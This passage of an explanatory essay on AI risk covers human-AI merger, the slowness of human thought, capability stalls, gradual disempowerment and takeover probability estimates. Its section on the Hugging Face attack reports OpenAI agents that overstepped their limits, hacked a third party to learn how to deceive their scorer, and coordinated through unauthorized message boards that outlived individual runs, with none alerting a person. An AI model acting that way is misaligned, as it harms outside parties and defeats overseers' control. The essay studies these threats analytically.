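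| What differed between the two entries | How often the judges preferred the first version |
|---|---|
| A cause the model ranked highly, against one it ranked low | 51.2 percent |
| A plea for effort, against none | 76.8 percent |
| "World-class" writer, against "skilled" writer | 61.2 percent |
| A harmful cause, against no cause | 40.5 percent |

A result of 50 percent would mean that the difference had no effect on quality, and the confidence interval for the first row, 48.7 to 53.6 percent, includes that value. The models were able to do better work, since they did so when urged to make an effort, but they did not do better for the outcomes they had said they preferred.

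Models did, however, write worse entries when winning would fund something plainly bad, so the stated consequences affected their work. But Zhou and Ackerman picked causes that developers had probably trained models to oppose, and poor work that results from a trained refusal is closer to following a rule than to pursuing a private goal. The study leaves open whether larger models, or outcomes that concern the model itself, would give a different result. Zhou and Ackerman also cite earlier work in which measured preferences predicted a model's advice on donations and what it refused to do. Preferences may therefore influence what a model recommends without motivating it to work harder.

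### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, a test of skill at breaking into software. Each task allowed only one route to success, which the test's creators estimate could not work on 30 to 40 percent of the target programs. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 found a way to leave messages for one another, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

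OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research examine about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and written reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents mainly sought information about the scorer, the program that would mark their work. Agents with impossible tasks could pass only by deceiving the scorer, and they hoped to find clues on Hugging Face's computers about how it worked. The investigators sorted the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, and an agent could have several.

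| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Looking around for anything useful | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60 of the 100 agents acted mainly to learn about the scorer, and about 30 acted mainly to find solutions or other agents' records.

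The agents went beyond their instructions and often acknowledged this in their reasoning. One wrote that the attack was outside the intended scope, but added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out. Ethical doubts rarely changed what the rest did. In all the records, the investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none did.

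Nearly everything the agents sought made sense as a means of passing the test. They had worked out answers within hours, but held them back because they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. That belief was false, and it led to a real attack on Hugging Face. According to METR, OpenAI ran no such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they had.

However, many agents worked on projects that could not help them pass, and some volunteered for trials that would probably ruin their own chances. One agent with a large budget left wrote "Sacrifice rational" and agreed to end its run for the benefit of the group. An agent with a strong wish to survive, or a simple drive to raise its own score, would not have done that.

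The agents' willingness to help other agents is the episode's best candidate for a preference that went beyond the task, but it also has more ordinary explanations. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, and agents may have read one another's requests as instructions. OpenAI researchers also reported that these models had been setting up unauthorized message boards in various forms since at least May. That looks like a lasting habit, but repeatedly using the same method doesn't show that the models have a lasting goal.

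The message board also allowed a goal to continue after the agents pursuing it had stopped. When the agent that started the board was running low on budget, it passed its notes to a new agent with the same task and far more budget, which then organised hundreds of others. People therefore can't assume that a machine's task will end with its run if machines can leave notes for one another.

The account of motives needs some caution because the investigators had only six days and relied on AI agents to read most of the records. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5 percent of the attackers. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and the investigators did not have time to check in detail how motives had been classified. An agent's written reasoning may also leave out what drove its choice. Still, the majority was 97 agents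 in 100, so it would remain a majority even if many were misclassified.

In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators called the incident "a major warning shot". The warning is about persistence. Two-thirds of the sampled agents were seeking infrastructure or login details that belonged to other people, even though nothing in the incident required an agent to want power for its own sake.

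### Results that would move either side

The evidence so far mostly fits the view that machines lack a drive to dominate. But that view is much less reassuring than it was in 2019, when LeCun and Zador counted on people to choose the goals. In July 2026, people set the goal of passing a test and wrote down the limits, but hundreds of agents broke them. An AI system could therefore take control from people while pursuing a task, without any desire of its own, if it were capable enough and its developers had not taught it to stop.

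If models kept pursuing one outcome even when no task called for it, sceptics would have to give up the stronger claim that today's systems want nothing for themselves. Researchers could leave agents idle with a large budget and a range of permissions, and see whether the agents used them to keep running or gain further access. Researchers could also repeat the writing competition with prizes that concern the model itself, such as a promise to keep it running. A win rate of 60 percent or more for such prizes, across models and kinds of work, would show that the model's ranking motivated its work.

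Evidence from inside the models would be stronger. Mazeika and colleagues trained simple programs to predict a model's preferences from its internal activity, and the predictions were more accurate for larger models. This shows that the information is present, but not that the model acts on it. To test that, an experimenter would have to weaken or strengthen the pattern of activity that represents a preference and see whether the model's behaviour changed. If changing a single pattern that represented staying in operation affected shutdown tests, essays and long programming jobs, it would be hard to deny that the model had something like a desire.

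Those who expect machines to develop desires should become less confident if such searches keep failing in the most capable models, especially those trained for a long time on scored tasks. Palisade's test could help here if researchers trained a goal into a model over many tasks instead of writing it in the prompt. The narrow explanation would have much stronger support if clear instructions still ended all resistance, but if the model kept resisting despite them, the task would have become a more lasting goal.

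The Hugging Face agents could supply some of this evidence. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside researchers to find out whether particular training runs rewarded the behaviour, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's remedies address the cause. If correcting a few faulty rewards removes the behaviour, the agents had learned a bad way of doing tasks. They had learned something more general if it still returns in new settings. About 95 percent of the attackers ran on an unreleased research model that METR could not test. OpenAI has deactivated and encrypted the model and barred its own researchers from using it.

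## Whether a human partner can keep pace with a machine

Supporters of merger propose making people part of AI systems as one remedy for the risk that those systems may overstep their limits while pursuing a task. Shostak's remark about putting an engine in a horse illustrates the main objection. If the machine keeps getting faster and the brain does not, the machine will spend most of its time waiting for the brain, and anyone who removes the brain will gain an advantage.

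Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* predicts that competing governments and companies will build machines that outperform all opponents, "whether human or cyborg". *Artificial Superintelligence and Brain-Computer Interfaces*, a slide presentation, favours implants but also forecasts that the silicon part of a merged mind will grow far more powerful than the biological part, and that market forces will then push people towards silicon alone. The slides call the result "still you", much as Kurzweil regards the mostly non-biological mind he expects to have as human.

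### Ten bits a second

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. In the game Twenty Questions, 20 good questions can pick out one thing from about a million, or 2^20. The player who chose that thing needs a few seconds to think of it, which suggests that thought runs at 10 bits a second or less. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, start from this game and find similar rates across many human activities. According to Caltech Magazine's *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought*, they reviewed existing studies and ran no new experiments.

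They count the different results a person could have produced in a given time, ignoring variation that makes no difference to the task, such as how hard a typist strikes the keys. A fast typist writes 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. Because English is so predictable, each character carries only about one bit, and the typist produces about 10 bits a second.

Finger speed might limit the typist, so Zheng and Meister also looked at feats that separate taking in information from acting on it. In 2023 the American Tommy Cherry studied a scrambled Rubik's cube for 5.5 seconds, put on a blindfold and solved it. The cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, so he took in about 65 bits at 11.8 bits a second. A champion who memorized a shuffled pack of cards took in nearly 18 bits a second, and one who memorized binary digits took in 5. Professional players of the video game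 StarCraft move their fingers very fast but reach about 10 bits a second, because they have fewer keys to choose from than a typist.

These rates are tiny compared with what the senses collect. The colour-sensing cells in one eye can send about 1.6 billion bits a second, so behaviour uses roughly one bit in every 100 million.

### What critics say about the estimate

The figure of 10 bits a second is a rough average. Zheng and Meister's list includes 28 to 45 bits a second for reading and 39 for speech. *What Needs to be Known* (2025), a comparison of human speech with animal communication, cites estimates of 39 bits a second for the sounds of speech and about 13 for the words. Angle's *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, published by the implant maker Paradromics, puts the ceiling at under 50. A fivefold disagreement would matter a great deal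 to a psychologist, but much less in a comparison with machines that exchange millions of bits a second.

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, objected that the estimate omits the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. He told The New York Times (2024) that including them would give a "vastly higher bit rate", but he found the argument about conscious tasks "pretty airtight". In 2025 he and J. A. Pruszynski published a reply in *Nature Neuroscience*, *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second*.

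Sauerbrei's objection shows that the brain as a whole does far more than the estimate measures. It doesn't show that a merged mind could keep pace, because the machine would have to wait for the person's conscious choices, not their sense of balance. Supporters of merger could more usefully reply that bits measure how many options a choice rules out, not how good the choice is. A doctor's decision to operate may convey a single bit but draw on thirty years of experience.

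### Why more electrodes may not speed up thought

Musk argues for brain implants because he thinks fingers are too slow to convey a person's thoughts. Zheng and Meister call this belief the "Musk illusion". A person could have any of about a thousand thoughts in the next second, so it feels as though all of them are present at once, but they come one at a time. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer through an implant at about 10 bits a second, and suggest he use a telephone instead.

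No interface measurements so far contradict them. The table compares several interfaces with the typist on the same scale, assuming five characters a word and one bit a character. It ignores mistakes, which makes the less accurate devices look better than they are.

| Method | Words a minute | Bits a second |
|---|---|---|
| Implant decoding attempted handwriting, 2021 | 18 | 1.5 |
| Implant decoding finger movements on an imagined keyboard | 22 | 1.8 |
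| BrainGate speech implant, 2024 | 32 | 2.7 |
| Neuralink typing, company figure | Up to 40 | 3.3 |
| Implant decoding attempted speech, 2023 | 62 | 5.2 |
| Fast typist | 120 | 10 |
| Person giving a talk | 160 | 13 |

Cursor control looks faster. Neuralink's best users match the 8 to 10 bits a second that the company gives for a mouse, but scores from different pointing tests are hard to compare. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* measured mouse users at only 4.8 to 6.4 bits a second. In the same tests, users of the Brainfingers device, which needs no surgery, reached less than 0.5. Implants will probably get faster.

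*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) explains why the gains may level off. An interface can record a huge number of signals, a decoder can turn some of them into possible words or movements, and the person can confirm only a few of those as what they meant. Extra electrodes improve the recording and decoding, which makes the result more accurate and can save the person some effort, but they don't make the person decide sooner what to say next.

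Suppose a decoder detects a word before the person has chosen it. They might have been reading the word silently, or have considered and rejected it. If the machine waits for confirmation, it has to work at the person's pace. If it goes ahead, it acts on a prediction about the person, which might be useful but isn't the same as the person taking part.

Sending information into the brain faces a similar problem. A pianist's skill depends on the strength of their own hands, the timing of their own muscles and years of correcting mistakes, so copying their brain activity into another person would not transfer the skill. Jiang thinks stimulation might speed up practice but not replace it. He leaves open whether facts and abstract ideas, the kind of knowledge a merged mind would need most, would be easier to write into a brain.

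He also leaves open whether people have a faster inner stream of thought that their bodies hold back, since every measurement so far comes from people using their ordinary senses and muscles. Chess provides evidence against this, because grandmasters examine possible moves one after another, even though examining several lines at once would give them a powerful advantage. Zheng and Meister suggest that brains first evolved to steer small animals towards food, and an animal can go in only one direction at a time. That is speculation, but if the limit comes from how the brain is organized, a better connection to a computer will not remove it. Zador told Scientific American that "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass it".

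### Bostrom's doubts about interfaces

Bostrom reached a similar conclusion in 2014 without the 10-bit estimate. According to *SRG 4*, a reading group's summary of *Superintelligence*, he thought brain-computer interfaces were unlikely to produce superintelligence, partly because of the health risks. Implants can cause infection and bleeding, and in one study Parkinson's patients with deep brain implants did worse than others on tests of verbal fluency, attention and memory.

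He also doubted that implants would do much for healthy people, who can get most of the benefit from a desktop computer. The eye already sends nearly ten million bits a second to a large part of the brain that has evolved to interpret them. Sending more would achieve little unless the parts of the brain that interpret the information also got faster, and those parts make up most of the brain. Engineers who could replace all of them would have built a general AI, and would not need to implant it in a person.

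This is the strongest form of the case against implants, but it applies only to the end of the process. Before then, there might be some years when machines are better than people at certain kinds of thinking and worse at others, and a close connection could be valuable during that time. In The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, Bostrom himself thought that enhancing people would lead machines to overtake them sooner, because cleverer people would make faster progress in computer science. He still favoured enhancement because he hoped wiser people would handle the change better.

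### The arithmetic of waiting

Suppose a project takes a person 100 hours. AI can do 90 hours of that work a hundred times faster, in 0.9 hours, but the person must still do the other ten. The project now takes 10.9 hours, about nine times as fast as before, and the AI is idle for 92 percent of that time. Even an infinitely fast AI would make the project only ten times as fast. A rival that used AI for all the work, at the same hundredfold speed, would finish in one hour.

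In general, if a share h of the work goes through a person and the machine does the rest s times as fast,

speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

| Share of the work that goes through a person | Machine 100 times as fast | Machine 10,000 times as fast | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 9.2 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 percent | 50 | 99 | 100 |
| 0.1 percent | 91 | 909 | 1,000 |

A merged system runs at least half as fast as the machine alone only if h, the person's share of the original work, is no more than 1/(s − 1), where s is how many times faster the machine is than the person. If the machine is 100 times as fast, the person can do about 1 percent of the original work. If it is 10,000 times as fast, the limit is about 0.01 percent. As the machine gets faster, the person must therefore do a smaller share to keep the merged system above half the machine's speed.

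An implant changes this very little. If the person spent two of their ten hours typing and reading, and the implant eliminated those two hours, the speed-up would rise from about 9 times to about 11 times. The person would still spend the other eight hours understanding the problem and deciding what to do.

The machine doesn't always have to wait, though the calculation assumes it does. It could start on the next job while the person checks the last one, and a company could hire more people to check the machine's work. The human delay also matters less when the work includes slow physical steps. If each laboratory test took 100 days, a scientist who spent one day choosing each test would slow the project by only 1 percent. The delay matters most in work done entirely on computers, such as trading, hacking and much of AI research.

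### What experiments with human-AI teams found

Speed would matter less if adding a person improved the results. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. It measured differences in performance with Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores.

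Human-AI teams did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two partners working alone (g = −0.23, 95 percent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The combination beat both partners when people were the better one (g = 0.46), but it did worse than AI alone when AI was better (g = −0.54).

One set of experiments in the collection shows both effects. Participants sorted photographs of birds with 81 percent accuracy and the AI with 73 percent, but together they reached 90 percent. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55 percent accuracy and the AI with 73 percent, but together they reached only 69 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to ignore the machine.

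A person who reduces a machine's errors can start adding to them as the machine improves, even if the person's own performance stays the same. Suppose the person catches half of the machine's mistakes but wrongly overrules it in 10 percent of the cases it gets right. If the machine alone is wrong 20 percent of the time, the person lowers the error rate to 18 percent. With a better machine that is wrong 2 percent of the time, the same person raises the error rate to nearly 11 percent.

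The experiments date from January 2020 to June 2023, so nearly all used AI much weaker than today's. In more than 95 percent of the systems, the person made the final decision, and only three experiments gave each partner the parts of the task it did best. Results were better for creating things, such as text or images, than for choosing between options, though the gain in creation tasks over the better partner alone (g = 0.19) could have been due to chance. These are reasons to think people could design better teams. But as AI improves, it will outperform people on more tasks, and the experiments found that adding a person hurt results most on tasks where the AI was already better alone.

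Studies from 2025 used stronger models. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave 776 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble real product problems and found that one person with AI did about as well as two people without it. They did not test AI alone, so the study cannot show whether the people were still needed. Bean, Payne and colleagues also tested language models alone in *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions*. Given descriptions of patients, the models identified a relevant condition about 95 percent of the time. Members of the public who consulted the same models did so less than 35 percent of the time, no better than people without them.

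Doctors would probably have asked better questions than the public did. People can also still add a lot to work that AI does badly. OpenAI's agents still fail at most of the company's longer research tasks without help. A researcher who can help when an agent gets stuck is a valuable partner now, but would be less valuable if agents rarely got stuck.

### Mixed teams in chess

Chess has the longest record of people working with machines that could beat them. In 1998, a year after losing to IBM's computer Deep Blue, the world champion Garry Kasparov played a match against Veselin Topalov in which both used computers. It ended 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. The computers had removed much of his advantage, which lay in calculation.

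In 2005 two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won an online "freestyle" chess tournament open to any mixture of people and computers. They used three ordinary computers and beat grandmasters who also had computers. Their skill was knowing which program to trust in which position. Mixed teams still did better than programs playing alone at a freestyle event in 2014, winning 53 games to 42, according to Kelly.

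Chess programs then became so strong that a person who overruled one was usually making a mistake. In top-level correspondence chess, where players may use computers and take days over a move, nearly every game now ends in a draw.

Supporters of merger can point out that people remained useful for at least 17 years after Deep Blue's victory. Real work is much less tidy than chess, so people might remain useful for longer. But chess programs improved on home computers over decades, with few people working on them, while AI companies now spend billions of dollars a year improving general systems.

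### What a slow partner could add

A person can choose a machine's goals without matching its speed. Twenty yes-or-no answers can select one plan from a million, and a machine could then spend a year carrying it out. Zheng and Meister imagine a paralysed person who controls a robotic suit with the words "sip beer" while the machine works out the movements. On this view, the human in a merged system would give a few orders and leave the machine to carry them out.

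How much the human partner decides depends on who draws up the options. If a machine narrows a billion possible plans to two, it has made about 29 bits of the choice and the person makes only one. People could keep more control by setting the criteria in advance, or by rejecting both plans and asking for others, but both take time. People also may not keep the better judgement, since Claude already comes out ahead of human researchers in more than half of Anthropic's own comparisons.

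People can give decisions legitimacy even if they are no better than machines at anything. Jiang notes that law and ordinary life rely on consent and responsibility, which require somebody who can recognize a decision as their own. Voters may want a person to answer for a prison sentence even if a machine would sentence more consistently. World championship chess matches still attract large audiences even though they exclude computers, which shows that people sometimes care more about who does something than how well it is done.

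Governments can also require a person to be present. European data protection law gives people, with some exceptions, a right not to face legally significant decisions that a machine makes alone. Under such a rule, slowness is no longer a disadvantage, because every competitor has to wait for a person. Zheng and Meister mention a similar rule in StarCraft, where organizers limit machines to human speed when they play against people.

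Rules of this kind work only as far as somebody enforces them, so they work well for courts and hospitals, which operate under one country's laws, but much less well for cyberattacks or an arms race. Zheng and Meister expect machines to set the pace on roads once the last human driver has retired. Engineers could then rebuild the roads for machines that process thousands of bits a second, and people would have to stay off them, as snails should stay off a motorway.

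### What would show that merged systems can compete

The clearest test would compare an AI system alone, the same system with an expert at a keyboard, and the same system with an expert who has an implant, all with the same computing power and deadline. If the expert at the keyboard beat the AI alone, that would show that people still contribute something. If the expert with the implant did much better still, that would show that the type of connection matters. Researchers would have to repeat the test with each new generation of AI, because the advantage of adding a human can disappear, as it did in chess.

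A laboratory could test the speed limit directly. If a person with an implant could convey 40 or 50 bits a second through deliberate, confirmed choices for several minutes, on a task where hands and voice never exceed 13, Zheng and Meister would be wrong about the Musk illusion. It would be just as striking if someone could follow two difficult conversations at once, or learn a body of facts faster through stimulation than by reading.

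Without results like these, the case for merger depends on work where people improve the outcome or where the rules require them. Companies could measure how often people improve the outcome by letting AI make some decisions alone and comparing them with decisions their staff approved or changed. If staff changes improved results in 2026 and still do so several models later, then human partners, however few bits per second they contribute, will have kept pace commercially.

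## How each path would change the risks

Any of the three paths could keep AI from overtaking biological intelligence and still leave people in danger. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei compares advanced AI to 50 million people, all much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, who appear somewhere in the world in about 2027, and asks what a national security adviser should fear. The newcomers might be hostile, but the other risks don't depend on what they want. Terrorists might use them, or a dictator or company might own them and use them to seize power. They might also cause mass unemployment while trading peacefully, or change the world faster than people can cope with.

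### A wall at three heights

If AI stalled below the level of a competent professional, companies would still need most of their staff, and governments would still need taxpayers and soldiers. Machines would be very unlikely to take over. By one measure, AI was still below that level in November 2026, when Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported testing six models on the organisation's own tasks. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two that scored highest on its capabilities index.

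AI systems have already out-argued champion debaters and hacked into a company, so a stall at today's level would not end propaganda, fraud or hacking. All three would probably also get cheaper. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, an attack that costs $1,000 today would cost about $6 in two years, though the fall might slow if research stalled too.

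People could also come to depend on mediocre machines. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) cites a study of doctors who used AI for 12 weeks to help find growths in the bowel. When they stopped using it, their detection rate was 21 percent lower.

A wall at the human level would be much less protective than it sounds, because developers can copy software. A million copies of a human-level expert, each working at ten times human speed, would do ten million expert-years of work a year. If a human expert works 2,000 hours a year and the copies never stop, the total would be nearly 44 million.

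Grace notes that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took a hundred thousand people several years. At three years each, that is 300,000 person-years of labour, which the million copies could match in 11 days. They could not build a bomb in 11 days, since much of the project was building factories and refining uranium. Researchers also duplicate each other's work. If a field has 100,000 human experts, the copies would supply a hundred times as much labour, but progress would be only about 16 times as fast, using the λ of 0.6 applied earlier to AI research.

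A million copies is a modest assumption. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million leading AI agents at once. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that by the end of 2027 one company will be able to run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human thinking speed, using 6 percent of its computing power. Karnofsky, in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, argues that machines with only human-like skills would be a "civilization-level problem" if they wanted to disempower humanity and were about as numerous as people.

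A wall at this height would still help overseers, because an expert could understand any single piece of the machines' work. The difficulty would be the amount of work to check. If checking takes as long as doing, checking 1 percent of ten million expert-years of work would take 100,000 experts a full year.

A capability wall well above the human level would leave nearly all the dangers in place, but it would change the competition between developers. Once the leader hit the wall, rivals could catch up. That would make it harder for one company or country to keep a permanent lead, but it would also give more groups very dangerous abilities.

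### The money and time in a stall

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, against $433 million in the whole of 2023. Investors pay for such growth because they expect more of it. A standard formula values a company as

value = next year's profit / (required return − expected growth)

If investors require a return of 10 percent and expect profits to grow by 7 percent a year indefinitely, a company is worth about 33 times next year's profit. If a stall lowers expected growth to 4 percent, the company is worth only about 17 times that profit, and investors lose half their money even though profits haven't fallen. Lenders who financed data centres would also suffer. Developers could recover part of the loss by keeping each model in use for longer, since they would have less reason to train a replacement.

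A stall would give governments time to write laws and researchers time to learn how to control AI. But if it caused a crash, it would hurt the companies that provide much of the money for safety research. The risks would also depend on what caused the stall. If algorithms stopped improving while the world's stock of AI chips doubled every year, after five years a better algorithm would have 32 times as many chips to run on, and the next advance would be more abrupt than if there had been no stall. A stall caused by a chip shortage would leave no such reserve.

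### Obedient machines and their owners

If machines want nothing for themselves, the danger of rebellion shrinks, though a machine might still overstep its limits while pursuing a task, as OpenAI's agents did. The danger from people who give machines harmful orders stays the same. Amodei compares fully obedient AI systems to mercenaries.

Would-be dictators have always needed other people's help. Suppose an illegal order needs the cooperation of 1,000 soldiers and officials, each 99 percent likely to obey. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them obey is about 1 in 23,000. If obedient machines replace all but ten of them, the chance rises to about 90 percent. The first figure is too low because real officials watch what their colleagues do, but replacing people with obedient machines still removes people who might have refused.

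Developers can train machines to refuse such orders. But a machine that keeps refusing them no matter what its owner says has something close to a lasting preference of its own, and developers would have to get that preference right. A filter such as the one in Bengio's Scientist AI avoids this problem, but the owner can switch it off. Making machines more obedient therefore partly conflicts with making them harder to misuse.

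### Losing control without a takeover

People could lose control even if nobody gave a harmful order. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well mainly because these systems cannot work without people. People influence them by voting and choosing what to buy, but also by being needed, since employers need workers, and rulers need people to pay taxes, run offices and fight. If AI does this work better and more cheaply, institutions have less reason to look after people.

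In the economy, firms that required humans to make decisions would lose business to firms that did not. Wages make up about 60 percent of US national output, and as they shrank, people would have less power to steer production through what they buy. In culture, an ideology that ruined its followers used to decline with them, but AI systems could keep spreading it. A government that got its revenue from AI companies and its security from machines would have less to fear from strikes, protests or disobedient soldiers.

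Kulveit and colleagues do not expect these systems to correct one another. For example, if a state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would depend on a government that no longer depended on them.

The process could be hard to notice because people might be getting richer. Suppose people direct 90 percent of an economy and machines direct 10 percent. If the human part stays the same size and the machine part doubles every two years, after 20 years people direct less than 1 percent of the economy but are no poorer. Kulveit and colleagues call this *relative* disempowerment. It becomes *absolute* if machines bid up the price of land and energy until people struggle to meet basic needs.

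The change may be sudden in some industries. In the economic model of *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), some firms gradually reduce their human share as AI improves. But where every firm is either all human or all machine, the human firms can disappear suddenly once machine production becomes cheaper.

*Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on the tokens AI systems process, compares a government funded by AI with governments that depend on oil revenue. It wrongly says that most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Their citizens are mostly comfortable but have little say in how they are governed, which makes these countries a better illustration of relative disempowerment.

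The essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that if wages disappear, income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. But an AI system can compete without owning anything, since a person can let it invest for them unsupervised. The essay also doubts that, with honest superhuman advisers, the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would compete until they lost power themselves. It concludes that a few people would end up with most of the power unless the AI systems are misaligned. It guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

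One reply is that legal ownership is a weak form of control. A guest interviewed by Wilbin points out that kings who owned everything on paper have ended up as figureheads. A small group who contributed nothing to a vast machine economy might find that nobody respected their property rights. The guest also thinks, though, that keeping people alive would be cheap and that their rights might survive. It would make little practical difference to most people whether a few hundred owners also lost their power.

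The essay's other main objection is that a gradual problem leaves time to respond. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) goes further and argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe only the feedback that makes matters worse. People who lose their jobs also organise, protest and vote, and societies have redirected technologies before. This is a good reason to doubt that people would lose power smoothly, but the outcome could still be bad, because Jedlička expects that fear of advanced AI could itself cause sudden social conflict before the technology arrives.

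### Dangers peculiar to merger

LeCun and Zador are reassured that machines did not evolve to fight for rank, but a merged mind would include a brain that did. That brain might bring human conscience as well as ambition, but the people who most wanted power would have the strongest reason to merge first.

Early users could gain a lasting advantage even if implant prices later fell. If merged investors earned 8 percent a year and others earned 5 percent, a dollar would grow over 30 years to about $10 for the merged investors and $4.30 for the rest. People who did not want an implant might then feel they had to get one to keep their jobs.

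Connected minds would also be open to attack. In 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration announced a software update for about 465,000 pacemakers because intruders could have changed their settings by radio. An implant that read from the brain could expose words its user had thought of but chosen not to say. One that wrote to the brain could be worse, because a victim might experience the intruder's signal as their own wish. Ultrasound has reduced drug cravings for weeks in an experiment, and a method that can reduce a harmful desire might in time create one. Nobody else could see such a signal and warn the victim, as people can with a misleading advertisement.

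An implant's manufacturer would have power similar to a hacker's without needing to break in. When Second Sight stopped supporting its retinal implants, which gave blind people some artificial vision, more than 350 people were left with devices that nobody would repair or update. Someone who relied on an implant to think would find it much harder to leave a company or refuse its new terms.

Looser partnerships carry a milder version of these risks. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that people will compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with independent AI agents. If such teams win business while their work drifts away from what people value, gradual disempowerment could proceed even while people still have jobs. Competition would also keep reducing the human share of the work, because people would slow the AI down.

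### Multiplying the conditions for takeover

Suppose a takeover by machines requires them to be far more capable than people, to pursue goals that conflict with human ones and to be separate from people. If the probabilities are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9, the chance that all three conditions hold is

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.36

These numbers are only illustrative, as are the changes to them in the table.

| Assumption | Capability | Goals | Separateness | Product |
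|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.36 |
| A low wall is likely | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.14 |
| Machines probably form no conflicting goals | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.07 |
| Merger is likely | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| Merger is likely and brings human ambition | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.26 |

In the last row, merger makes separateness less likely but conflicting goals more likely, and the second change cancels half of the reduction from the first. The product is an upper limit on the chance of takeover by this route, because machines that met all three conditions might still fail to gain power.

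Multiplying like this is correct only if each probability is the chance of a condition given that the earlier ones hold. Suppose the chance of conflicting goals is 0.6 if machines become highly capable and 0.1 if they do not. The overall chance is then 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.5, as before. But a takeover requires highly capable machines, so the calculation should use 0.6, which raises the product to 0.43. High capability and conflicting goals probably go together, since commercial pressure makes both more likely.

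The calculation also leaves out disasters that don't require a takeover. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts humanity as permanently disempowered if people lose meaningful influence and any realistic way to regain it, even if they remain numerous and prosperous. Suppose a takeover always happens when its three conditions are met, and that otherwise there is a 20 percent chance of permanent disempowerment by another route. The total risk is then 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.2, or about 49 percent.

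Now suppose developers make machines so obedient that the chance of takeover falls to 7 percent, but this obedience helps rulers and owners and raises the other risk to 30 percent. The total risk is then 0.07 + 0.93 × 0.3, or about 35 percent. Someone who looked only at takeover would think the danger had fallen by four-fifths, but the total risk would have fallen by less than a third.

### Carlsmith's estimate

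The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made a more detailed calculation of this kind in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He estimated the chance of each step, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| By 2070, people can affordably build highly capable AI that makes and carries out strategic plans | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% |
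| Systems that avoid unintended power-seeking are much harder to build than flawed ones that people would still want to use | 40% |
| Some systems seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% |

Multiplying Carlsmith's probabilities for each step gives about 5 percent, though he later raised his estimate to more than 10 percent. Small errors in the same direction compound over a long chain of steps. For example, adding ten percentage points to each of the first five steps raises the result from 5 to 12 percent.

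A capability wall would lower the first probability in the table. Useful tools without goals would lower the second, since people would have less reason to build agents. The table has no step for merger. It also has none for misuse by people, which Carlsmith was not trying to estimate.

In Luuk's chain for a fast catastrophe, one that takes no more than a couple of weeks, a superintelligent system would also need to have dangerous knowledge already or acquire it quickly, use it to gain control over something destructive, and then misuse that control. Slow laboratory tests would block this route if the system lacked the knowledge, but not if people had already built the destructive equipment and protected it with a single weak approval procedure.

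### Where opinions part

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) found in *Why They Disagree* that people who disagree about these risks mostly differ over how the world works and what will happen, rather than over values. They used language models to break down arguments that guests made on the Lex Fridman podcast between 2018 and March 2026. They then compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk and looked for the premises where the two sides first diverged.

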